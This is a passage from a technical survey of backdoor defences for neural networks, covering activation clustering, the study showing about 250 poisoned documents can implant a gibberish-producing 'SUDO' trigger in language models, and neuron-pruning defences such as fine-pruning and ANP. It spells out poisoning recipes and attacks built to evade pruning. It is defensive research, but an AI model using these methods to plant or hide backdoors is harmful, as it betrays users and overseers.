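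The tests covered three kinds of attack, including a clean-label one, on CIFAR-10 and a set of German road signs. The defence brought the attack success rate below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios and lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 2%. Against the standard attack with wrong labels, the defence succeeded in 22 of 24 scenarios, while the best of three earlier defences succeeded in 5.

This method may still fail when poisoned examples have correct labels. The guarantee for its voting step assumes that a network trained on clean data misclassifies at least half of the poisoned examples. When those examples are correctly labeled, the assumption holds only if the attacker's changes are strong enough to fool such a network.

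### False alarms in models that nobody poisoned

The original paper suggested treating a silhouette score above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 as a sign of poison, and no clean class in its tests scored above 0.11. However, when Xiang and colleagues trained clean networks of four designs on CIFAR-10, the highest score for any class was 0.52 for the wide ResNet, 0.29 for the compact ResNet, 0.24 for DenseNet and 0.23 for MobileNetV2. A threshold of 0.15 would have caused false alarms with all four designs.

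A higher threshold avoids these false alarms but misses real attacks. At a threshold of 0.52 for the wide network, the test missed more than half of the 18 attacks. Clustering separated the images well on this network, so a defender who had known which class to search could have removed most of the poison.

They left out exclusionary reclassification, the strongest test in the original paper, because checking both groups in every class would mean training 20 extra networks for CIFAR-10. They also argued that the test needs a fairly pure group. If the clustering leaves most of the poisoned images in the training data, the new network learns the backdoor again and assigns the removed images to the attacker's label, which makes them look genuine.

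Models can also have weaknesses that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 such weaknesses. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single class. Adding the word "tomatoes" reversed a film review classifier's classification of 90% of the test reviews.

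The total of 315 includes some cases that were counted generously. For example, one type of trigger mixes in half of another image, and the researchers found its near-perfect success unsurprising. The small patches are harder to dismiss. Many of them also worked on other models trained on the same data, which suggests that the models had learned the same superficial features from it.

Tao and colleagues checked whether activation clustering could recognise images that exploited these weaknesses. They calculated silhouette scores for sets of clean test images and for sets that also contained images with a trigger. The two ranges overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images. A threshold low enough to catch the triggered images would therefore also flag many clean sets.

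This experiment suggests that a high silhouette score is weak evidence of an attack, as do the CIFAR-10 scores. However, it used images given to trained models, so it doesn't measure how often a search of training data raises false alarms. Deleting the flagged examples wouldn't fix such a weakness in a model, because no poisoned examples caused it.

The researchers had more success retraining a model on triggers they generated during retraining. For one CIFAR-10 model, the success rate of patch triggers fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, but the half-image trigger still worked every time. Clean accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%.

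### Language models and the 250 documents

A language model's training text lacks class labels, and the poisoned documents in it can be extremely rare. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how rare they can be in 2025 experiments reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever they read the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from a real document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran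 each configuration three times, which produced 72 models.

The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how improbable the text is and is high for gibberish. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was clearly worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was roughly 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others. With 100 documents, no model reliably learned the backdoor.

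The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on about 260 billion. The poisoned share was therefore

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

For the smallest model, which trained on about 12 billion tokens, the poisoned share was about 0.0035%. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly the same, even though the share differed by a factor of more than 20. In a class of 5,000 images, a share of 0.00016% would be less than a hundredth of one image. Clustering a collection this large into two groups would almost certainly split it by something like language or subject, leaving the poisoned documents hidden in one of the groups.

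Producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour. Anthropic notes that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code. A filter for nonsense text might also easily find documents that end in hundreds of random tokens, but it would be less effective against a backdoor that produces fluent text.

The same study found that the number of poisoned examples mattered in a similar way in fine-tuning data, which developers use to adapt a trained model. These data have more structure because each example usually pairs a request with a response, so a defender could cluster the responses instead of the activations. One approach is to give each request to a trusted reference model and select the examples whose recorded response differs sharply from the reference model's answer. The defender then represents each selected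 response by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection (TF-IDF), and looks for a tight cluster.

Clustering responses could expose an attack in which many unrelated requests receive nearly the same reply. It requires a reference model without the same backdoor and poisoned responses that resemble one another. Random gibberish might pass the clustering step because two random strings share few words. The method is also hard to apply to the web pages and books used in earlier training, which have no separate request and response.

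### What filtering can reveal about the data

Removing suspicious examples can also leak information about the training set. When a filter's decision about one example depends on which others are present, an attacker can use that decision to find out whether a particular example was in the set. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a version of activation clustering that removes every group with fewer than 11 examples.

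The attacker adds ten copies of the image they are curious about. If the original isn't in the training set, the copies form a group of ten and the filter removes them. If the original is there, the group has 11 members and survives. The attacker can then query the finished model to see whether it learned the copies. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two outcomes, but its definition of the filter and its experiment fit this version.)

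The researchers trained 50 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, targeted 50 images, and judged each case by the size of the group that held the image's copies. Groups with fewer than 11 members never contained the original image. Groups with 11 or more contained it only 70.0% of the time, because other images sometimes joined the copies. Each original had a 50% chance of being in the training data, so this is a modest leak. The result also depended on sorting the data into 600 small groups, whereas the standard method makes only two per class.

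The same trick worked far better against filters that remove duplicate images. When the filter deleted every copy of a repeated image, a single mislabelled copy let the attacker identify 98.0% of the images in the training set while wrongly identifying only 0.01% of those outside it. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because models memorise repeated data much more readily.

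## How neuron pruning removes a backdoor from trained weights

People who download a trained network rarely receive its training data, which activation clustering requires. Neuron pruning needs only the network's weights and a clean set, a small collection of trusted, correctly labelled examples. The defender switches off the neurons that carry the backdoor, but finding them is hard without knowing the trigger.

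### Fine-pruning and the dormant-neuron hypothesis

Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their street-sign network that responded only when the sticker was present. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) saw the same pattern in networks for recognising faces and spoken digits. They reasoned that a network able to learn a backdoor as well as its ordinary task must have spare capacity, and that the backdoor occupies neurons the ordinary task doesn't use. The dormant-neuron hypothesis is that these neurons are nearly inactive on clean inputs. If this hypothesis holds, a defender can find them using only clean inputs.

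Fine-pruning has four steps:

1. Run the clean set through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. (In such a layer, a "neuron" means a whole filter and everything it outputs.)
2. Switch off the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and measure clean accuracy each time.
3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen limit, which was 4% in the original tests.
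4. Fine-tune the pruned network, which means training it a little further on the clean set.

Pruning usually starts with neurons that are inactive on every input, so removing them changes nothing. It then removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. The defender can't observe this fall, because measuring it would require the trigger. They continue until pruning reaches neurons that the ordinary task uses and clean accuracy starts to drop.

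The researchers tested pruning on three backdoored networks. The trigger for a face recogniser was a pair of sunglasses, as in the attack by Chen, Liu and colleagues. A noise pattern made a speech recogniser classify each spoken digit as the next one up, and a Post-it note made a traffic-sign detector misclassify signs, with no particular wrong label as the target. Pruning without fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate to 0%, 13% and 35% respectively. The rate dropped sharply only after the researchers had pruned 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, which supports the idea that these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

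#### Where the hypothesis breaks

An attacker who controls training can put the backdoor in neurons that the ordinary task needs. Liu and his co-authors built such an attack themselves. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its dormant neurons, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so the backdoor and the ordinary task have to share the remaining neurons. The attacker then restores the removed neurons with lower biases, which keep them inactive. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes these first and leaves the backdoor intact. On the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning disabled the backdoor. On the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.

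Fine-tuning is meant to deal with these shared neurons. Training changes a weight according to its effect on the error. The networks used ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their total input is negative, and a neuron that outputs zero for every clean example has no effect on the error. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore leaves dormant backdoor neurons unchanged but changes neurons that clean inputs activate. The table gives the attack success rate for both kinds of attack.

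| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row, and it never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The traffic-sign rates stayed higher partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. Two results from fine-tuning alone don't fit the explanation well. It removed the ordinary face backdoor, although it should have left that backdoor's dormant neurons unchanged. It also left more than half of the pruning-aware speech attack working, although that backdoor shared its neurons with the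 ordinary task.

The defense isn't guaranteed to work. The attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and could look for weights that a little more training on clean data would move only slightly, leaving the backdoor in place. Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise would amount to training from scratch, but they didn't work out how much a defender would need. They also noted that ranking neurons by average activation could miss a backdoor that works by suppressing normally active neurons or that depends on how strongly a neuron fires.

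The same neurons may also serve both the backdoor and clean examples when the trainer is honest. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested pruning on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, after an attack that used correctly labelled poisoned examples. Pruning the least active neurons until clean accuracy fell by 4 points did not change the attack success rate in three of the tested combinations and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others. According to the paper, the network learned the trigger with neurons it already used for clean examples, so no dormant backdoor neurons existed. The test covered only the pruning stage, not the fine-tuning that follows it.

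### Disturbing neurons instead of ranking them

Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang introduced Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. ANP finds backdoor neurons by slightly disturbing the model's neurons and identifying those whose disturbance most harms its performance on clean inputs.

Let h be the outputs of the previous layer, w the weights of one neuron and b its bias. The defender multiplies the weights by 1 + δ and the bias by 1 + ξ, so the neuron's output becomes

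φ((1 + δ)(w·h) + (1 + ξ)b).

Each neuron has one δ, which scales all its incoming weights by 1 + δ, and one ξ, which scales its bias by 1 + ξ. Both must lie between −ε and ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 0.4, the defender can scale a neuron's weights and bias to anything between 60% and 140% of their original size. The defender chooses δ and ξ for all neurons together to maximize the network's error on clean examples.

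Wu and Wang did this to three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had a backdoor with a fixed trigger, and one had a backdoor whose trigger varied from image to image. None of the images they used contained a trigger. At the same budget, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class. The clean network's errors didn't concentrate on that class.

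The backdoor, rather than the larger size of the target class, is probably what makes a perturbed network drift towards the target. The fixed-trigger attack relabelled 5% of the images in the other nine classes, which left 7,250 images in the target class and 4,750 in each of the others, and any network might favour a class it has seen more often. To test this, the researchers trained another clean network on equally unbalanced data, with genuine extra images in place of the mislabelled ones. Its error rate under perturbation was close to that of the ordinary clean network. A network with a backdoor from correctly labelled examples, which left all the classes the same size, still drifted towards the target.

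In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later saw the same drift in their own backdoored ResNet-18 and used it to detect backdoors. They warned that results varied a lot between repeated searches for a perturbation, probably because each search starts from random values.

#### One neuron worked through

Suppose a ReLU neuron carries part of a backdoor. On a certain clean image, w·h = 2.0, and the bias is −2.1. The total is

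2.0 − 2.1 = −0.1,

so the neuron is silent. The perturbation that activates it most strongly raises the weights by 40% and shrinks the negative bias by 40%:

1.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × (−2.1) = 2.8 − 1.26 = 1.54.

The neuron now fires on an image without a trigger. If its output pushes the network towards the target class, the network may misclassify the image as that class, as the attacker intended for triggered images.

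ANP gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which scales its weights but not its bias. A mask of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, and a mask of 0 prunes it. During the search, the defender adds δ to the mask. The worst perturbation of the pruned neuron then gives

(0 + 0.4) × 2.0 + 0.6 × (−2.1) = 0.8 − 1.26 = −0.46,

and the neuron stays silent. The finished network has no perturbation, so only the bias of −2.1 remains. Even if the trigger raises w·h to 5.0, which would have given the original neuron an output of 2.9, the pruned one outputs zero.

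### The objective and the algorithm

Write m for the masks of all n neurons, L for the classification error on the clean set, and ⊙ for multiplying each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own number. ANP looks for the masks that solve

min over m in [0, 1]ⁿ of { α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ in [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) }.

The first term is the masked network's error on clean examples. The second is its error on the same examples after the worst perturbation of its neurons within the budget. The number α sets the balance between them. Lowering it puts less weight on clean accuracy and more on removing neurons that raise the error when perturbed. The default is 0.2, which gives the second term four times the weight of the first.

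The single neuron shows how the two terms separate backdoor neurons from useful ones. Its total in the first term is 2.0m − 2.1, which is negative for every allowed mask, so lowering m doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Its total in the second term, under the worst perturbation, is 2.0m − 0.46, so lowering m weakens the false signal until the neuron outputs zero at m = 0.23. Momentum from earlier updates can carry the mask lower. A useful neuron with w·h = 3.0 and b = 0.5 outputs 3.5 on the clean image. Setting its mask to 0 would leave a constant output of 0.5 and increase the clean error, so the first term would push the mask back up.

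Checking every combination of pruned and unpruned neurons would be impossible, since a ResNet-18 has 4,810 of them. ANP therefore lets the masks take fractional values and adjusts them gradually:

1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean examples and draw a random δ and ξ for every neuron, within the budget.
3. Move each δ and ξ by ε in the direction that increases the error, then cut back any value that exceeds the budget.
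4. Hold the perturbation fixed, adjust the masks to reduce the weighted sum of the two errors, and keep them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new batches, 2,000 times by default.
6. Prune every neuron whose mask is below a threshold, 0.2 by default, and set the other masks back to 1.

The alternation matters because the worst perturbation changes as the masks change. The random draws in step 2 matter because a silent ReLU neuron has zero gradient, so step 3 can't move it. In the worked example, about 44% of random draws make the neuron fire, so a single update could easily miss it, but at least one of 2,000 updates will almost certainly catch it.

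ANP adjusts only the 4,810 masks and never retrains the weights, while fine-tuning a ResNet-18 adjusts about 11 million weights. ANP can work with a small clean set mainly because having so few adjustable numbers leaves less room for memorising a few hundred images.

#### Networks with batch normalisation

Many image networks, including ResNet-18, contain batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's total before the non-linear function. If z is the total, the layer computes

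γ × (z − mean of z) / (standard deviation of z) + β,

where γ (the scale) and β (the shift) are numbers learned in training. Suppose the defender multiplies a neuron's weights and bias by 1.4. Its total, the mean and the standard deviation over the batch all grow by the same factor, so the perturbation cancels out and the next layer receives the same numbers as before.

ANP avoids this by perturbing γ and β instead of the weights and bias, and it applies the masks to γ instead of the weights. Pruning a neuron then sets its scale, γ, to zero, which cuts off everything its filter detects.

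### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used ResNet-18 and six attacks. The researchers trained the backdoored networks on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and took 500 of the remaining images as the clean set. They ran each defence five times and used the same ANP settings against every attack.

BadNets put a small checkerboard in the corner of the image. Blend mixed faint random noise into the whole image. The input-aware attack used a different trigger for each image. One version had a single target class, and another moved each class to the next one up. CLB and SIG used correctly labelled poisoned examples, CLB with checkerboards in all four corners and SIG with a wave pattern. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then the attack success rate.

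| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.73% / 99.97% | 92.18% / 5.34% | 90.20% / 0.45% |
| Blend | 94.82% / 100% | 92.40% / 65.39% | 93.44% / 0.46% |
| Input-aware, one target | 93.89% / 98.49% | 91.57% / 20.73% | 92.62% / 0.88% |
| Input-aware, all classes | 94.10% / 92.88% | 92.28% / 32.36% | 92.79% / 0.86% |
| CLB | 93.78% / 99.94% | 91.91% / 3.40% | 92.67% / 3.98% |
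| SIG | 93.64% / 94.26% | 91.64% / 0.32% | 93.40% / 0.28% |

On average, ANP lowered the attack success rate by 96.44 points and clean accuracy by 1.47 points. Fine-pruning lowered them by 76.33 and 2.00 points. The gap in attack success rate comes from Blend and the two input-aware attacks. The methods were about equal against CLB, and against BadNets ANP lost more than twice as much clean accuracy as fine-pruning.

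Ordinary fine-tuning with a high learning rate removed backdoors almost as well as ANP, with an average reduction of 94.55 points, but it lowered accuracy by 7.04 points. ANP took about four minutes per network, compared with 24 for fine-pruning.

Fine-pruning also worked against both attacks that use correctly labelled examples, unlike the pruning of spiking networks in *Temporal Poisoning*. The fine-tuning stage may account for much of this, since fine-tuning alone reduced SIG's success rate to 0.40%. A backdoor from such examples therefore isn't necessarily hard to remove, even if pruning alone misses it.

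Part of ANP's advantage probably comes from searching every layer for neurons to prune, whereas fine-pruning searches only the last convolutional layer. In a small network for handwritten digits, Wu and Wang lowered the attack success rate from 99.99% to 0.43% by pruning just two neurons in the second convolutional layer, and clean accuracy stayed at 99.04%. When they restricted ANP to the fully connected layer, they had to prune 150 neurons, and accuracy fell to 92.48%. They suspected that a network detects a simple trigger in its early layers, mainly with a few neurons.

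An audit of defence benchmarks in *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) also found fine-pruning weak outside BadNets. Fine-pruning removed the backdoor from all 11 of the audit's BadNets networks, with removal meaning an attack success rate of 5% or less. But when fine-pruning, fine-tuning and a related retraining method were each applied to 23 networks with four other kinds of backdoor, only one of the 69 attempts succeeded. Fine-pruning's early results came from three attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well it works against others.

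### How much clean data ANP needs

Wu and Wang repeated the experiment with 5,000 and with 50 clean images. The table gives their results averaged over the six attacks, with clean accuracy first and attack success rate second. Without a defence, average clean accuracy was 94.0% and the average attack success rate was 97.6%.

| Clean images | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 86.7% / 2.2% | 93.5% / 1.9% |
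| 500 | 92.0% / 21.3% | 92.5% / 1.2% |
| 50 | 90.4% / 34.2% | 87.5% / 2.1% |

With only 50 images, ANP still removed backdoors but lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points on average. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy less with the same number of images, but it often left the backdoor working, and the Blend attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time.

The paper says that ANP always reduced the attack success rate to below 5% with 50 images, but it reports an average of 5.70% for Blend, with a standard deviation of 8.87 points across the five runs. At least one run must have gone much worse than the average. The BadNets result, including the standard deviation, is also identical for 50 and 500 images, which could be a copying error.

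Oddly, accuracy was lower after fine-pruning with 5,000 clean images than with fewer. Wu and Wang suggest that the network quickly memorises a set of 500 images and then changes little. The benchmark audit found the opposite pattern on networks without a working backdoor, where fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 with all of it. Whether more clean data helps probably depends on how the defender sets up the fine-tuning, so neither result can be assumed to hold in other settings.

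ANP does much worse with very little data. In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and Chen (2022) gave it ten CIFAR-10 images, one per class. Clean accuracy fell from about 88% to between 50% and 68%, and the attack success rate after pruning ranged from 13.9% to 76.2% across five attacks. They counted a rate below 15% as a successful defense, because their measure included images from the target class and even a clean network would score around 10%. ANP met that threshold for only one of the five attacks.

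They also found a reason for the failure. With enough clean images, the perturbed network assigned far more images to the target class than to any other, whereas with ten, its predictions spread fairly evenly over the classes. The search could still find perturbations that caused errors, but those errors no longer helped identify the backdoor.

The same thing happened on a small network with six convolutional layers. Against BadNets, ANP lowered the network's accuracy from 86.0% to 77.3% with 5,000 clean images and to 49.8% with 50. Chai and Chen attributed the drop to pruning in batch normalisation, which removes a neuron's whole output, and a network with few layers has less to replace it. They had a reason to look for ANP's weak points because they were proposing a successor, but Wu and Wang hadn't tested a clean set that small.

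### Budget, balance and threshold

The perturbation budget ε has to be large enough to activate the backdoor neurons but small enough to distinguish them from ordinary neurons. Against BadNets, ANP worked for ε between 0.2 and 0.7, with an attack success rate of 7.45% at 0.2. Larger budgets lowered clean accuracy because the optimisation no longer found good masks. ANP also worked with the balancing coefficient α anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. At α = 1, which removes the perturbation term, the attack success rate stayed high throughout the optimisation.

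A more thorough search for the worst perturbation can strengthen or weaken the defence, depending on the perturbation budget. With a small budget of 0.1, one step per update left the Blend attack with a success rate of 65.19%, while ten steps reduced it to 0.90%. With the default budget of 0.4, one step reduced the rate to 0.46%, but ten steps left it at 31.34%, even though ANP pruned 296 neurons instead of 233. According to the researchers, a strong search with a large budget makes too many neurons look suspicious, and ANP can't identify which of them belong to the backdoor.

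The network with ten steps had a working backdoor but higher clean accuracy than the network with one step (94.28% against 93.44%). A defender therefore cannot detect this kind of failure from accuracy on the clean set.

Wu and Wang recommended pruning by a threshold on the masks rather than by a fixed share of neurons. A ResNet-18 had to lose about 5% of its neurons before the backdoor stopped working, while the smaller MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of accuracy beyond that point. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked for both networks and for two larger ones, but MobileNet-V2 needed a smaller budget of 0.2, so the settings don't carry over entirely. Chai and Chen had trouble finding any threshold that both removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy on their small network.

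Wu and Wang advised tuning ANP's settings against a known attack and using the same values on the suspect network. Their results supported this, changing in similar ways across BadNets, Blend and CLB as the settings changed. However, the defender would need a second network with a backdoor whose trigger they know, and that network should probably resemble the suspect one.

Published results can make the threshold look easier to choose than it is. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used framework with 20 attacks and 32 defences, picks ANP's threshold using the attack success rate on the test set, according to the audit by Xu and colleagues. A real defender can't measure that rate without the trigger.

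In the audit, the researchers estimated how much this helps. They applied ANP to networks trained with at most ten poisoned images each, too few to install a backdoor, so any loss of accuracy came from ANP itself. With the benchmark's threshold, ANP lowered accuracy by 2.49 points (95% interval 0.39 to 4.60) on networks that followed the BadNets recipe. With a rule that never used the attack success rate, the loss rose to 6.44 points. For WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, the loss rose from 1.78 to 6.79 points. The researchers had predicted that the losses under the two rules would differ by no more than a point.

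A drop of six points matters more if the defender doesn't know whether the network has a backdoor. ANP prunes whichever neurons look sensitive, and clean networks also have some sensitive neurons, so the pruning doesn't show whether a backdoor is present.

### What ANP assumes

To use ANP, the defender must be able to read and change the weights, so customers who can only send requests to a company's server can't use it. A defender with that access can use ANP on a network trained by a dishonest contractor or provider, without having the training data or knowing the trigger or target class.

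The clean set must have correct labels and resemble the network's training data. In the CIFAR-10 tests, it came from the same collection as the training images. A user who photographs a few hundred road signs in another country would have a less similar set, and the experiments don't show how well ANP would work with it.

Pruning also works only if the backdoor depends on neurons that the defender can remove without ruining the ordinary task. This seems to hold for many attacks. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 attacks, many designed to hide either the trigger in the image or the poisoned examples among the activations. Most still left prominent backdoor neurons, which made them vulnerable to defences that work on the weights. But an attacker who controls training can repeatedly weaken those neurons while implanting the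 backdoor, which spreads it across the network and leaves few obvious neurons to prune.

ANP as Wu and Wang defined it needs a classification error to maximise. Disturbing the right neurons in a backdoored classifier makes it wrongly predict the target class, which raises the error on clean examples. Language models and image generators don't choose from a short list of classes, so a defender would first have to find another measure of error that rises when the backdoor's neurons fire.

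## Later pruning methods and pruning in language models

ANP finds backdoor neurons by disturbing neurons and measuring the error on clean images. Later methods use other signs, such as how strongly a neuron magnifies its input or how large its weights are. Some beat ANP on image classifiers, but the rankings differ a lot between studies. Language models are harder to prune, partly because researchers disagree about which parts hold a backdoor.

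### How each method picks neurons

Zheng, Tang and colleagues proposed channel Lipschitz pruning in 2022 for defenders who have no clean data at all. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest factor by which f can magnify a change in its input:

L = max over x ≠ x′ of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

A small sticker has to change the network's output a great deal, so the neurons that detect it should have unusually large constants. The defender can estimate a filter's constant from the model file alone by multiplying the largest singular value of its weights (the most the weights can stretch an input) by |γ|/s, where γ is the batch-normalisation scale and s is the stored standard deviation. They then prune every filter whose estimate is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average for its layer. If the average is 1.0, the standard deviation across the layer is 0.2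 and the limit is three standard deviations, they prune every filter above 1.6.

The same researchers proposed a second test based on a neuron's pre-activation, the total it computes before applying its non-linear function. In a backdoor neuron, clean and triggered inputs should give clearly different totals. Batch-normalisation layers store the mean and variance of these totals from training, which included the poisoned examples. The defender recalculates both on a clean set and prunes the neurons whose values have changed most. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal distributions with the old and new values, which is zero if they are identical. A defender who has the poisoned training data can instead look for neurons whose totals form two separate clusters. A dishonest trainer might defeat the first version by recalculating the stored values on clean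 images before releasing the model.

Reconstructive neuron pruning, from 2023, damages the network's ordinary task and then looks for the neurons that get in the way of recovery. The defender first changes the weights to raise the error L on a small clean set, which harms the ordinary task but largely spares the backdoor. They then freeze the damaged weights θ̂, give each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 as in ANP, and look for the masks that solve

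min over m in [0, 1]ⁿ of L(m ⊙ θ̂).

Backdoor neurons don't help the network classify clean images, so their mask values tend to fall. The defender then prunes the neurons with the lowest values.

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, used the size of a neuron's weights. Training usually shrinks weights that contribute little, so a filter with large weights should matter to the ordinary task. When the researchers measured how much removing each filter raised the clean error, most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters with the same effect. Their method therefore penalises size. If ‖θⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of filter j's squared weights, the defender uses a small clean set to find the masks that solve

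min over m in [0, 1]ⁿ of { L(m ⊙ θ) + λ Σⱼ mⱼ‖θⱼ‖ }.

Suppose two filters have sizes 4 and 1, and removing either would raise the clean error by 0.001. With λ = 0.0005, the value used in the experiments, removing the larger filter lowers the penalty by 0.002, so the method prunes it. Removing the smaller one lowers the penalty by only 0.0005, so the method keeps it.

This penalty would miss backdoor filters with small weights, which some attacks produce. The defender therefore starts by shrinking the clean filters, raising the clean error much as in reconstructive pruning. A separate calculation on the original network protects the filters that clean accuracy depends on.

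Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, also test the opposite of each pruning decision. If a mask removes the backdoor and keeps the ordinary task, its inverse should do the reverse. Each filter has two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The number a represents the task that the filter serves, and s represents how far both tasks share it:

mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s·σ(k(0.5 − a))

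inverse = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s·σ(k(a − 0.5)).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and k sets its steepness. With a steep curve, a filter with a = 1 and s = 0 has a mask near 1 and an inverse near 0, so it stays in the finished network. If a = 0 and s = 0, the mask is near 0 and the inverse is near 1, so the defender prunes the filter. If s = 1, both values are near 1 and the filter stays whether a is 0 or 1.

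Since the defender doesn't have the trigger, the method creates substitutes for it from a small set of clean images. It alters each image until the full network and the inverse-masked network both assign it the same wrong class, which steers the search towards the backdoor's neurons. It then adjusts the masks so that the pruned network classifies the altered images correctly.

### Comparisons with ANP

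Li and colleagues compared their method with four others against ten attacks, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Every method except channel Lipschitz pruning used 500 clean images. Seven of the attacks, including BadNets, Blend and WaNet, used familiar kinds of trigger. They class the other three (FC, DFST and LIRA) as feature-space or adaptive attacks, which are harder to remove. The table gives the average attack success rate for each group and the average clean accuracy over all ten attacks.

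| Method | Seven familiar attacks | Three harder attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.5% | 99.3% | 92.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 47.6% | 89.8% | 84.4% |
| ANP | 3.5% | 39.5% | 89.9% |
| Channel Lipschitz | 4.1% | 61.8% | 88.5% |
| Reconstructive | 1.7% | 15.3% | 91.1% |
| Weight magnitude | 1.2% | 10.7% | 92.2% |

These averages are calculated from the paper's results for individual attacks, because some of its printed averages don't match those results. For example, the printed average attack success rate for reconstructive pruning is 7.60%, but the ten individual results average 5.8%.

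Channel Lipschitz pruning did almost as well as ANP on the familiar attacks, even though it uses no data. The methods differed more on the harder attacks. FC still succeeded 77.4% of the time after ANP, but only 1.6% of the time after reconstructive pruning. Even the weight-magnitude method left DFST with a success rate of 20.4%.

As with BackdoorBench's threshold for ANP, the comparison probably makes the rival defences look better than they are, because the researchers adjusted them to perform best against different attacks.

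Pruning also worked less well when fewer images were poisoned. With 2,500 or more poisoned images, the weight-magnitude method reduced the success rate of BadNets to about 1%. With 250, it left a success rate of 10.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 85.8%. When the attack aimed to shift each image to the class after its true one, 250 poisoned images gave a success rate of 63.5%, and pruning lowered it only to 44.4%. An attacker who poisons fewer images may therefore get a weaker backdoor that is harder to prune.

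Dunnett and colleagues ran a broader comparison in BackdoorBench, with eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three poisoning rates. They varied the clean set from 2 to 100 images per class. Each cell in the table below gives the median attack success rate, then the median loss of clean accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy. FT-SAM is a fine-tuning method, included for comparison.

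| Method | 2 per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5% / 3.2% | 6.0% / 6.2% | 12.4% / 0.4% |
| ANP | 51.4% / 0% | 25.2% / 0% | 16.7% / 0% |
| Chai and Chen's weight masking | 79.0% / 0% | 74.7% / 0% | 66.5% / 0.4% |
| Reconstructive | 71.1% / 0% | 80.6% / 0% | 80.6% / 0% |
| Invertible masks | 5.6% / 17.3% | 4.7% / 9.8% | 4.2% / 6.5% |
| FT-SAM | 4.6% / 19.0% | 4.8% / 3.6% | 3.3% / 0% |

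Here fine-pruning beats ANP at every size, and reconstructive pruning leaves most backdoors working. Reconstructive pruning may have pruned too little, since it barely reduced accuracy. Its settings may not transfer well from ResNet-18, where it performed strongly, to other networks and datasets. A lack of clean data can't explain the difference between the studies, since 100 images per class means 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, twice as many as in the other study.

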